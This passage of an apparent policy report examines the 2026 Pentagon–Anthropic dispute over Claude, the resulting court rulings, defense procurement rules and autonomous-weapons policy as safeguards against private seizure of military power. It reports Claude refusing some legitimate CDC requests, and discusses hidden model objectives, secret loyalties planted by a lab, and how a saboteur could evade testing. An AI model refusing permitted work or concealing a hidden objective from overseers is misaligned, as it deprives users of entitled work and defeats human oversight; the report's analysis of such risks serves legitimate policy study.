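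The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had quietly refused the contract term. Lin did not believe this. The restrictions had been in place while the Pentagon granted the company security clearances and praised its work. The government's lawyers had also written that the Pentagon feared tampering regardless of its contract rights, so by their own account, the risk would have remained even if Anthropic had signed. At a hearing, Lin asked whether the government could end a contract purely to stop a company from criticizing the president. Its lawyer declined to give a yes or no answer.

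Lin also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply before the government acted. She cited a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier that found even Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company, was entitled to both.

Finally, she held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in the older law. Congress was worried about enemies who secretly corrupt equipment, while Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment came instead from Michael, the official negotiating the contract. Nothing in the records showed that anyone had considered a milder measure.

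Lin didn't accept all of Anthropic's arguments. She rejected its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action against the company. She also stressed that the Pentagon could choose another AI supplier. Fortune (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight the ruling.

### The appeals court's ruling for the government

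A month later the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon could exclude Claude under the 2018 act. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk of the kind the act covers. They also held that weighing such risks was a job for the president and the secretary (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

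On free speech, the majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a term it considered essential, not because the company supported more regulation of AI. The majority also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the act more narrowly. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic did fall within the definition of a supply chain risk, but this must be a slip, since that was the majority's position. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that she had already strongly criticized Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May, while Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box."

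The two courts disagreed about why the government acted, but they were judging different measures. Lin reviewed a ban covering every federal agency and every military contractor's private business. The government conceded that no statute authorized the ban on contractors. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, under a law with a broader definition of risk. The exclusion may have been lawful and the wider ban unlawful.

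On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its lawyers argued in the petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the judges took key definitions from a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats.

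On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would take the case, noting that it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by then, and the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude stands until it acts.

### Whether Anthropic could change or stop Claude

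In his March 2 assessment, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during a war. He repeated the warning in a sworn statement on March 17, but in his next statement, a week later, he discussed only the danger of future updates. The government's lawyers eventually told Lin that real-time access to the model was not the Pentagon's "true concern."

Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut, explains the retreat. Once the company gives a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot open, alter or shut down that copy, or see what users ask. To change Claude's behavior, it has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before the Pentagon approves it. Claude Gov includes a monitoring program that scores how risky each request is, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the program cannot block anything.

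Anthropic's two restrictions were only promises in a contract. If an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance, the company could not have stopped it and might never have found out.

The D.C. Circuit emphasized a different kind of influence, which comes from Anthropic training Claude to refuse some tasks. The majority noted that these limits had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Lin discussed one such case, in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. She saw no sign of bad intent, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

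These findings are compatible, because a lab can lose all access to a model at delivery and still have decided during training what the model will refuse to do. An unexpected refusal during an operation could be as damaging as a remote shutdown. But the military can test the model on realistic tasks beforehand to find refusals, and it can keep another model ready.

Hidden behavior is harder to find. The Pentagon tests Claude by giving it prompts that imitate real uses and comparing its answers with those of other models and people. The government gave Lin no evidence that these tests would miss a flaw planted by Anthropic, so she had no reason to doubt them. But passing such tests is weak assurance against a secret loyalty, because in the experiment by Marks and colleagues, the team that could only query a model failed to find its hidden objective.

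The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so even after excluding Anthropic, the Pentagon needs the same protection against whichever lab replaces it.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The best argument for the government is that a commander must know before a battle what a system will do. If a contract forbids some uses, someone has to decide in each doubtful case whether the ban applies, perhaps while missiles are in the air. A command system may contain products from twenty companies, and if each added its own limits, officers could not keep track of them. Voters also have no say over who runs Anthropic, whereas they can remove a president who misuses the military.

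Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier of essential AI should not keep control over lawful military uses. He agrees that national security should not end judicial review, and that a company may criticize the government and decline its business.

Anthropic's supporters answer that the Pentagon could already have bought from someone else. Amodei had offered to help it switch. A maker also knows where its product fails, and arms companies routinely tell customers what their products cannot safely do. If a company can lose its other customers for refusing one use, few companies will refuse anything. Anthropic warned in its petition that other US companies could now face punishment for turning down Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit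 Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

The two arguments are more compatible than the dispute suggests. The government can insist on a supplier that sets no limits without forbidding a contractor from using Claude in a customer service chatbot. The government's strongest reply is that Claude also reaches the military inside other companies' products, so ending Anthropic's own contract would not remove it from them. Lin answered that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his assessment, and that ordinary contracting rules already seem to let the government exclude subcontractors.

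Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). If that was true, Anthropic's restrictions would have barred little that the Pentagon wanted to do. But they would have given the company grounds to dispute borderline cases, and Hegseth said he objected to any company having that power.

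### What other labs accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it too ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. The contract language OpenAI published is more permissive than this suggests. It allows use for all lawful purposes and bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control.

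OpenAI also described a "safety layer" around its models, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. He was criticizing a rival that had just taken his company's place, but the wording of the contract supports part of his complaint. The Pentagon can weaken a limit tied to its own policy by changing that policy, whereas changing Anthropic's restrictions would have required both sides to agree.

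Hegseth's January directive applied to every contract for AI services, so the classified-network agreements that Google, Nvidia, SpaceX and others signed in the spring probably also contain the "any lawful use" term. Without the full contracts, it is hard to tell whether any company won exceptions or only a statement of shared principles.

An "any lawful use" term leaves the limits on military AI to Congress, the courts and the executive branch's own lawyers. During an operation, these lawyers matter most because they decide what is lawful before a judge can hear the case. They may approve uses that Congress never considered. For example, agencies can already buy some personal data from commercial brokers, and a model could combine millions of those records into profiles of individuals.

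Some employees of the rival labs OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Unlike the Google employees who protested against Project Maven in 2018, they did not stop their employers from taking the work.

### How hard Claude was to replace

Civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury removed it by the end of the following week. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Agencies could manage without Claude, at least for office tasks.

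The Pentagon needed longer and gave itself about six months. Trump threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help during that time. Trade associations told Lin that their members might have to re-engineer products containing Claude to keep their Pentagon contracts. The 180 days ended at the beginning of September, and in late August Lin was still referring to Anthropic tools in use at the Pentagon. There seems to be no public account of when the last of them was removed or how well their replacements worked.

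The government also wanted Anthropic's newer technology. In April the company announced Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills, and Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was starting to use it. The government offered no evidence to explain why it would work on sensitive projects with a company it considered a security threat. Perhaps officials wanted the best available model and were determined to show that no supplier could set terms.

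Anthropic had much more to lose than its contract, which was worth up to $200 million. It estimated that the full set of restrictions would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." Even $2 billion would be 20 times the contract's average ceiling of $100 million a year. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in the first weeks, worried about being associated with it.

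Lin's injunction protected Anthropic from most of this, but some of the pressure has returned since the D.C. Circuit's decision. Lawyers at Blank Rome told contractors to consider no longer using Anthropic's products at all, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors unsure of their position.

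### What follows for the three views

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is evidence against the view that a lab can gain armed force by becoming a supplier. In February 2026, Anthropic did not win the terms it wanted, even though its model was part of the targeting system, a war was about to start, and the Pentagon needed months to replace the model. US forces went on using Claude. Anthropic's main leverage was its ability to decline to supply the next model. That could matter a good deal over time, because a delivered copy does not improve while competing models do, but it would not have stopped an imminent operation.

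The view that the government keeps control predicted the outcome better. The Pentagon began moving to other suppliers that were willing to accept its terms. Davidson and colleagues had hoped that terms of service would restrain a powerful leader. Hegseth could not rewrite Anthropic's terms, but he could get a similar product from OpenAI on terms he liked better. Terms of service would be a strong safeguard only if all the leading labs insisted on the same ones.

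Whether the dispute supports the view that these companies mainly strengthen the executive branch depends largely on which court understood the government's motives. If Lin is right, senior officials used national security powers to punish a critic, and other suppliers have reason to keep quiet. If the D.C. Circuit majority is right, the Pentagon was protecting itself from an unreliable supplier, as any careful customer might. Either way, the executive branch ended up with AI suppliers that had agreed to fewer limits. Still, Lin's injunction protected most of Anthropic's business for months, which shows that a court can restrain officials in such a dispute.

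The dispute provides little evidence about a company that wanted to seize power secretly, because Anthropic announced its objections and offered to leave. A company planning a coup would accept every term, praise the Pentagon and try to get its model into as many systems as possible. An "any lawful use" term would not hinder it. The Pentagon treated Anthropic's open refusal as a sign of possible sabotage, but a saboteur would avoid drawing attention. Finding a saboteur would take the kind of audit that Davidson and colleagues propose, which neither the designation nor the new contract terms are known to provide.

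Hegseth could also threaten Anthropic because several labs had models nearly as good as Claude. If one lab were years ahead of the others, the government would find it much harder to give up that lab's AI, because doing so might mean losing a war. It could still try to compel the lab under the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth threatened to do. He never used the Act against Anthropic, so no court has decided whether it would have let him remove the company's restrictions.

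## What contracting rules require and where they give way

The Pentagon could drop Anthropic because other labs were ready to sell it a similar model. Procurement law is supposed to keep such alternatives available. It requires agencies to seek competing offers, check that prices are fair and record who approved each purchase. Congress wrote most of these rules in response to waste and favoritism, not to prevent a seizure of power.

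Some contracting rules would make it harder for a company to hide what it builds. A company that has to let the government inspect its accounts would find it harder to conceal a second production line, and an army with a system's source code can search it for hidden functions. But nearly all of these rules apply only when the government is buying something, so they wouldn't cover a drone that a company builds with its own money and offers to nobody.

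| Rule | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | Does it reach a company acting outside a contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Agencies | Contracting officers, rival bidders, auditors and courts | No |
| Certified cost data | Contractors, on some large contracts | Contracting officers, auditors and the Justice Department | No |
| Work reserved for officials | Agencies | The agencies themselves, inspectors general and Congress | No |
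| Conflicts of interest | Officials and, through contract terms, companies | Ethics offices, contracting officers and the Justice Department | Only if an official is involved |
| Data rights | Both sides of a contract | Contracting officers and courts | No, though the government may keep rights it already has |
| Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Organizations within the Defense Department | Senior Pentagon officials | No |

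### Competition and the reasons for skipping it

Since 1984 federal law has made open competition the normal way to award a contract. A defense agency may buy from one company without competition only for reasons listed in 10 U.S.C. 3204, such as urgency, national security or the lack of any other capable supplier. A contracting officer must justify the decision in writing and certify that the justification is accurate and complete. Larger awards need approval from more senior officials.

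Rival companies do much of the enforcement. A bidder that thinks an agency broke the rules can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. A protest to the GAO usually freezes the contract for up to 100 days. Palantir used this system to challenge the Army's plan to develop its own intelligence software without properly considering commercial products. Days before the 2016 election, a judge ordered the Pentagon to change course, according to Fortune's *Trump, Palantir, and the Battle* (2017).

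A citizen who thought Palantir was becoming too powerful could not file a protest, because only companies with a chance at the contract can. Even a court that agreed with the citizen would have no grounds to act, because competition law allows one company to win every contract as long as it makes the best offer each time.

Agencies are also awarding contracts without competition more often. Noncompetitive awards rose from 12.6% of all federal contract awards in the first half of 2025 to 14.8% in the first half of 2026, according to The Next Web's *A Pentagon memo tells staff to spend $244m with Palantir*. Palantir has received $3.2 billion in federal contract commitments since 2024, about half of it through contracts that nobody else bid on.

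### The $244 million Palantir memo

In a one-page memo on August 4, 2026, titled "Funding Palantir," deputy defense secretary Steve Feinberg told the Pentagon's acquisition chief and comptroller to "fund up to $243.9M for Palantir services" by the end of March 2027, or about $1 million a day. He also told them to look for more money through the end of 2028. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* (2026) reports that Feinberg issued the memo, while The Next Web and Jamison (2026), in *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027*, call it a draft.

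Feinberg wrote in the memo that Palantir was helping the department understand delays in making and maintaining munitions. He did not say which products the money would buy or which part of the budget it would come from. Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*, pointed out that Feinberg also gave no legal reason for avoiding competition. Greg Williams of the Project on Government Oversight thought the memo might only be a request for ideas, but he said the omission suggested that officials either did not know the requirement or saw no need to repeat it.

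A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that such memos were standard practice and covered many companies, but declined to name any others. The official linked this one to Business Operators for National Defense, a program that brings private executives into the Pentagon to speed up weapons buying. Jamison reports that the Pentagon hoped to recruit about 250 of them.

Even with an instruction to find money, a contracting officer would still have to sign a justification before making a new award without competition, although that officer works for people who answer to Feinberg. If an existing Palantir contract already covers the services, officials may be able to place an order under it instead of making a new award, and the public might never see a separate justification.

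Feinberg's financial disclosures list no Palantir holdings. The Next Web cites a ProPublica database showing that at least 100 administration officials have investments in the company, and President Trump's 2025 disclosure lists a stake of at least $1 million. These records don't explain why Feinberg wrote the memo, but in it a senior official chose the supplier before anyone had publicly defined the purchase. That fits the view that these firms' fortunes depend on who runs the executive branch.

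### Cost data and the commercial exemption

When the Pentagon buys from a single supplier, it cannot judge whether the price is fair by comparing offers. The Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962 therefore requires contractors on some large contracts to disclose their costs and certify the figures. If the figures are wrong, the government can recover the overcharge.

Congress has steadily narrowed this requirement. It originally applied to contracts above $100,000. In 2025 Congress raised the threshold to $10 million, whereas inflation alone would have brought it to about $1.1 million. A supplier can also split its sales into smaller contracts to stay below the threshold. Toh and Ayoub report that the parts maker TransDigm avoided providing certified data on 95% of its contracts between 2017 and 2019 and made $20.8 million in excess profits. The law now also exempts "nontraditional" contractors,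 a category meant for companies new to defense work.

Commercial products are exempt too, on the theory that ordinary customers would refuse to overpay. In the 1990s Congress extended this exemption to military products "of a type" that the public uses. The Pentagon has applied it to licenses for Palantir's Maven Smart System and to Anduril's autonomous maritime drones. Palantir sells related software to companies for managing supply chains, and Anduril says it builds the drones from off-the-shelf parts. Toh and Ayoub object that commercial customers rarely need armed drones or software for classified data, so commercial prices are a poor guide. Honeywell doubled the price of an engine for the Chinook helicopter after the Pentagon classified it as commercial.

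Cost records are more useful than prices for detecting a private stockpile. If a factory bought warheads for 1,000 missiles and delivered 800, an auditor could ask about the other 200. But when the Pentagon buys missiles at a fixed commercial price, it may never see the records of those purchases. Even certified data would be an imperfect safeguard, because contractors provide it mainly to negotiate a price and may not have to report what they build for themselves.

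The Pentagon may get more financial information by another route. *Pentagon Memo Seeks Access to Contractor Financial Systems* (Jamison, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Feinberg ordered the development of software to automate access to contractors' financial systems. The software's value as a safeguard would depend on whether it covered commercial suppliers and whether anyone compared purchases with deliveries.

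### From white paper to production

Other Transaction agreements avoid most of these rules. Congress created them for the Pentagon in 1989 so that universities and companies unused to government paperwork could help develop new technology. An agreement for a prototype usually goes through these steps:

1. A Pentagon office publishes a problem, such as how one person could direct many drones, and leaves the design to the companies.
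2. Companies send short white papers describing their solutions.
3. Officials invite the most promising companies to make a presentation and then a full proposal.
4. The two sides negotiate the price, deadlines and rights to the technology. Many standard contract clauses apply only if the parties choose to include them.
5. The company builds a prototype and the military tests it.
6. If the prototype succeeds and officials chose the company competitively, the Pentagon can order production without another competition.

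The only required competition may therefore take place before anyone has built anything. By the time the Pentagon places a large order, the other companies may have stopped working on the problem. The sums can also grow quickly, as with Anduril's follow-on contract for the Army's new command system, which has a ceiling 18 times the value of its prototype agreement. In that case, however, the Army could compare Anduril's prototype with Lockheed Martin's before it chose.

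To use one of these agreements for a prototype, the Pentagon generally has to involve a nontraditional contractor or a small business, or get private parties to pay at least a third of the cost. But a company that sells a lot to the military can still count as nontraditional if it has recently avoided contracts subject to the strictest accounting rules. Toh and Ayoub found that large contractors frequently qualify and that primes have received most of the money.

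Spending through Other Transaction agreements rose by about a third each year, from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, according to GAO figures that Toh and Ayoub cite. The GAO has also found that the Pentagon lacks reliable data on what happens after the prototype stage, including how often prototypes lead to production. Without that data, Congress cannot easily tell whether the agreements bring in useful new weapons or only make buying easier.

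The Pentagon has also struggled to learn how the technology works. In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit began asking companies to complete worksheets on how they tested their AI and prevented tampering. A 2022 review found that contractors often left out even basic details about their algorithms. The department lacked suitable staff and tools to check the answers and depended on vendors to monitor themselves.

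Losing bidders have less chance of exposing a bad decision, because the GAO reviews few protests over these agreements and courts have disagreed about when they can hear such protests. Officials can negotiate stricter terms than those in a standard contract, such as requiring source code, inspections of company stockpiles or disclosure of every AI model used in development. But they would have to think to ask for these terms, and the company would have to agree.

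### The Army's agreements with Palantir and Anduril

An enterprise agreement sets prices and terms for many future purchases from one company. Jamison reports that the Army replaced its 75 Palantir contracts with a ten-year agreement worth up to $10 billion, which was meant to speed up delivery and end fees to resellers. The agreement covers licenses for the Maven Smart System and the prototype of the TITAN ground station.

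The Army's March 2026 agreement with Anduril also runs for ten years, but its ceiling is twice as high, at $20 billion. Spread evenly, that would be $2 billion a year, more than double Anduril's defense revenue in fiscal 2025. Palantir's agreement averages $1 billion a year, slightly more than its 2025 defense revenue. The Army describes what it buys from Anduril as commercial technology, so Anduril may not have to certify its costs for many orders.

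Buying in bulk can save money, and replacing dozens of contracts with one can make spending easier to follow. Both figures are only ceilings, so the Army can still switch suppliers. But a unit that needs software this month will find it much easier to order from Palantir at an agreed price than to organize a competition, and rivals can rarely challenge a single order. The Army can become locked in to one vendor this way even if it never promises to keep buying.

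A broad agreement also makes it easier for political leaders to favor one company, because a senior official can then increase the supplier's revenue by telling offices to order more. An investor or AI lab with influence over that official would benefit, and so would a president who wanted a dependable supplier. Neither the company nor the official gains any right to command troops.

Congress can still control the money each year. Feinberg made Maven a program of record in March 2026, writing that this would provide "stable funding," according to DefenseScoop (2026). The change also gives lawmakers a specific budget line to examine or cut. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested more than $1.5 billion to expand access to Maven, which exceeds what it had earlier planned to spend on the system through 2029.

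### The argument over speed

Reformers think the old rules did more harm than good. In an October 2024 essay, *The Defense Reformation*, Palantir's Shyam Sankar argued that mergers among contractors and a slow bureaucracy had weakened the United States against China. Anduril has published a similar argument, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz says the current system keeps out innovative companies. A startup may run out of money while it waits for a contract, and it may need accountants and lawyers for government work before its first sale.

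Complaints about Pentagon bureaucracy are much older than these companies. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld declared war on it on September 10, 2001, saying that many businesses had given up on working with the department. Christian Brose, now Anduril's chief strategy officer, has described service members with a dozen chat windows open, copying information by hand between machines. Soldiers can die while the Pentagon follows a careful process for replacing such equipment.

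Hegseth has adopted much of the reformers' program. He told the department to buy software through Other Transaction agreements or commercial solutions openings, a simplified way to buy new commercial technology. In November 2025 the Pentagon began a wider overhaul, with instructions to "accept more risk." In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave agencies 120 days to update their procurement processes so that they could quickly adopt advanced AI from several vendors.

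Critics reply that the rules slow buying because someone has to check the purchases. One expert told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Other Transaction agreements were a perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals. Toh and Ayoub argue that the cost rules mostly require figures an honest business already keeps, and that contractors can bill the government for the expense of complying.

If faster buying brought in many new suppliers, it would make a private seizure of power harder, because the military would depend less on any one company. The evidence so far is mixed. The Air Force's drone wingman program has two aircraft makers and six potential software suppliers. But Palantir won 40% of the unclassified money awarded through commercial solutions openings in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026). That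 was only $27 million, so a few awards could change Palantir's share substantially.

The Pentagon has also put fewer people in charge of autonomous systems. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reports that Hegseth created a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, reports that Hegseth announced the new command in September, partly because acquisition was not keeping pace with technology. One manager can cut duplicate projects and ensure that different drones work together. A company or politician seeking influence over these weapons would also have fewer people to persuade.

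### Work that only officials may do

Contractors may not perform inherently governmental functions, which federal law defines as work so closely tied to the public interest that government employees must do it. Acquisition rules list the command of military forces as an example, and Pentagon policy also reserves combat for the military. The Army therefore cannot hire an Anduril manager to command a brigade or pay the company to fight a battle. This is the contracting rule that most directly prevents a company from acquiring armed force through a contract.

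Contractors can still come close to combat when they repair weapons, analyze intelligence or train crews. In 2018 the Marine Corps hired General Atomics to fly surveillance drones in Afghanistan, and the company supplied both the aircraft and the people who flew them. Different rules would have applied to an armed mission.

Automation makes the limit harder to apply. Suppose a company's engineers decide how confident a drone's software must be before it treats a truck as a military target. They have not given an order, but their choice affects whom the drone attacks. The rule depends on a person performing each task and on officials being able to tell which tasks require public authority. It offers little guidance on choices that engineers make months before a battle.

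Agencies themselves largely enforce the rule on what they may outsource. If a defense secretary wrongly hired a company for armed patrols, inspectors general could investigate and Congress could refuse to pay, but few outsiders could sue. A company that armed its own employees without a contract would not break the rule, because it restricts only what agencies outsource.

### Conflicts of interest

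Federal employees commit a crime if they take part in a government matter, such as a contract, that affects their own finances. Only the Justice Department can prosecute them. The law mostly doesn't cover broad policy, such as a general shift toward drones.

A company that helps write the requirements for a weapon normally should not compete to build it, because it could write them to fit its own product. Contracting officials can demand safeguards or waive this restriction, which does not automatically apply to Other Transaction agreements. Executives who join Business Operators for National Defense create a similar risk, since they could learn about rivals' plans and problems while advising the Pentagon.

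*The Pentagon awarded $350M to a firm* (Davis and Faturechi, October 2026) describes awards to a company tied to a senior Pentagon official. For one of them, a $281 million consulting deal, the Pentagon used an Other Transaction agreement and took no competing bids. The deal's size and form shocked experts. Congress intended these agreements mainly for new technology, and using one for consulting removes many of the usual checks on a purchase where favoritism is a particular concern.

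These rules cover financial interests, but people who help seize power may have other motives. An official who favored a company out of ideology or personal loyalty, with no financial stake in it, could comply with every disclosure rule. Disclosure still gives journalists and Congress something to investigate, as when senators questioned Michael Obadal about his Anduril shares.

### Who may use and repair the software

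The government's rights to software depend largely on who paid to develop it. If the government paid the full cost, it can normally use and share the software as it likes. If it split the cost with the company, it can usually give the software to other contractors for government work. If the company paid the full cost, the government gets much narrower rights. Commercial software usually comes with a standard license.

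Anduril and Palantir develop many of their products with private money and sell them largely finished. Taxpayers therefore don't pay for the failures, but the Army may have no right to give the source code to another company, such as Lockheed, for repairs. Even when the government has rights to the code, it may be unable to use them in an emergency if the contract does not require the company to deliver a copy.

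All terms of an Other Transaction agreement are negotiable. Toh and Ayoub warn that companies can keep more of the rights to work the government has paid for, which may make later repairs slower and more expensive. In 2025 Congress considered requiring contractors to give the military the information it needs to repair its own equipment, but dropped the requirement from the final defense bill.

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum addresses suppliers' power more directly. It requires agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which US forces depend. Companies also may not prevent its use or make major changes without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, but they can grant exceptions of up to a year, which they must report to the White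 House.

If agencies follow the White House memorandum, it will do more than any older procurement rule to stop a company from changing who controls a weapon. It requires testing as well as contract clauses, and the testing matters because a company planning a coup would readily sign the clauses. But the White House did not explain how agencies should find a hidden function, and a satellite service such as Starlink will remain under its owner's control whatever the contract says. Nobody outside the government can enforce the memorandum in court, and a later president can revoke it.

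The memorandum also replaced a Biden administration policy that required agencies to assess and test high-impact military AI, such as software that uses biometric data to track people for military action. Toh and Ayoub had criticized the old policy for its broad waivers and weak reporting to Congress. The Trump administration gave itself 90 days to write new governance rules, and part of its guidance will be classified.

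### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not ban them. Its current public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), distinguishes weapons that can choose their own targets from semi-autonomous ones, which may attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon can choose and attack targets itself, but a person watches and can stop it.

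The same drone can be a semi-autonomous or an autonomous weapon, depending on how the military uses it. Anduril's Altius drones can recognize and track targets and coordinate with each other. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to decide whether to attack. That restriction makes the drones semi-autonomous weapons. If the military dropped it, they could become autonomous without looking any different.

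The rules are also hard to apply to specific target groups. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a commander sends a drone swarm to attack a formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to hide by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may search for individual tanks, or whether they would then be choosing targets that no operator had selected.

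An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs approval again before the military fields it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The officials must check that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a commander can exercise that judgment when deciding to deploy the weapon, which may then operate without a person approving each attack.

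The directive also requires a new review if a change in algorithms or intended targets takes the weapon beyond what officials approved. It requires protection against tampering and technology that the relevant staff can audit. These rules help guard against a secret loyalty, but someone would have to notice that an update had made an important change, and a company hiding such a change would describe the update as routine.

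The senior review does not cover several kinds of weapons, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles by attacking incoming weapons and other equipment, and autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Officials can also waive the review for "urgent military need," which the policy does not define. In 2019 the Pentagon said that no weapon had ever needed the review, and in 2023 it declined to say whether that had changed. Since 2025 Congress has required the Pentagon to report waivers to the congressional defense committees, with the reasons for them and their duration.

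The directive covers only the Defense Department, so it does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones (Human Rights Watch, 2023). It also would not apply to an armed drone that Immigration and Customs Enforcement bought or one that Anduril built for itself. Even within the Pentagon, it excludes cyber systems, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. Software such as Maven could therefore be exempt from a review designed for autonomous weapons even when it selects targets for a human to approve.

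The June memorandum required the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, 2026, and the Pentagon to review it every year after that. Just Security described the update as still pending in July, and by early December there was no clear public sign of a new version. The secretary can relax the policy without congressional approval, and the president can replace the officials who conduct the reviews. The directive is therefore better at preventing a company from getting a weapon into service unnoticed than at preventing a president from ordering one.

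### Testing cuts and the next defense bill

The reviewers need evidence about how a weapon behaves, and much of it should come from the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. It oversees testing of 268 major systems and approves the test plans for many of them. Hegseth halved its staff in 2025 and ended its contractor support. The administration then proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

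The military services and suppliers still run their own tests, but their staff often want a program to continue. The central office can report failures without risking a project of its own. With fewer people, it will have less time to look for secret loyalties, which are harder to find than ordinary faults.

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved stronger rules in its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense bill. The draft would write the directive's review process into law, so a defense secretary could no longer abolish it with a memo. Autonomous weapons would need a way for operators to intervene and take manual control, and would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. The draft would also forbid using AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

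The proposal has support from both parties, since the Republican majority accepted text based largely on a Democratic bill. It would encourage the Pentagon to use more autonomous weapons, and its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in rival Democratic bills. The records could help investigators find out who changed a weapon's behavior if the manufacturer could not alter them. None of these provisions has legal force unless it becomes part of the final act, and the testing office would have to enforce several of them with far fewer people.

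## What US law says about private weapons and private armed groups

Weapons law applies to a drone that a company builds with its own money and keeps, although contracting rules do not. Federal statutes restrict who may possess machine guns, missiles and explosives, and every state bans private military units in some form. Most of these laws make exceptions for people acting with government authority, and defense technology firms often have that authority.

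### Machine guns, missiles and explosives

Congress passed the National Firearms Act in 1934, after gangs had used machine guns and sawed-off shotguns during Prohibition. The act requires a federal record of every especially dangerous weapon in private hands. The U.S. Code's *General Provisions and Exemptions* (2023) defines a machine gun as a weapon that automatically fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger." Its definition of "destructive devices" includes bombs, grenades, mines, rockets with more than four ounces of propellant, and missiles with more than a quarter ounce of explosive. Anduril's Barracuda-500 would almost certainly be a destructive device once it had a live warhead. Keeping its parts separate would not necessarily exempt it, because the act also covers some sets of parts from which someone could readily assemble such a weapon.

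A company that makes these weapons normally needs a federal license. It must also register each one with the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) by the end of the business day after it is made. Possessing an unregistered one is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison.

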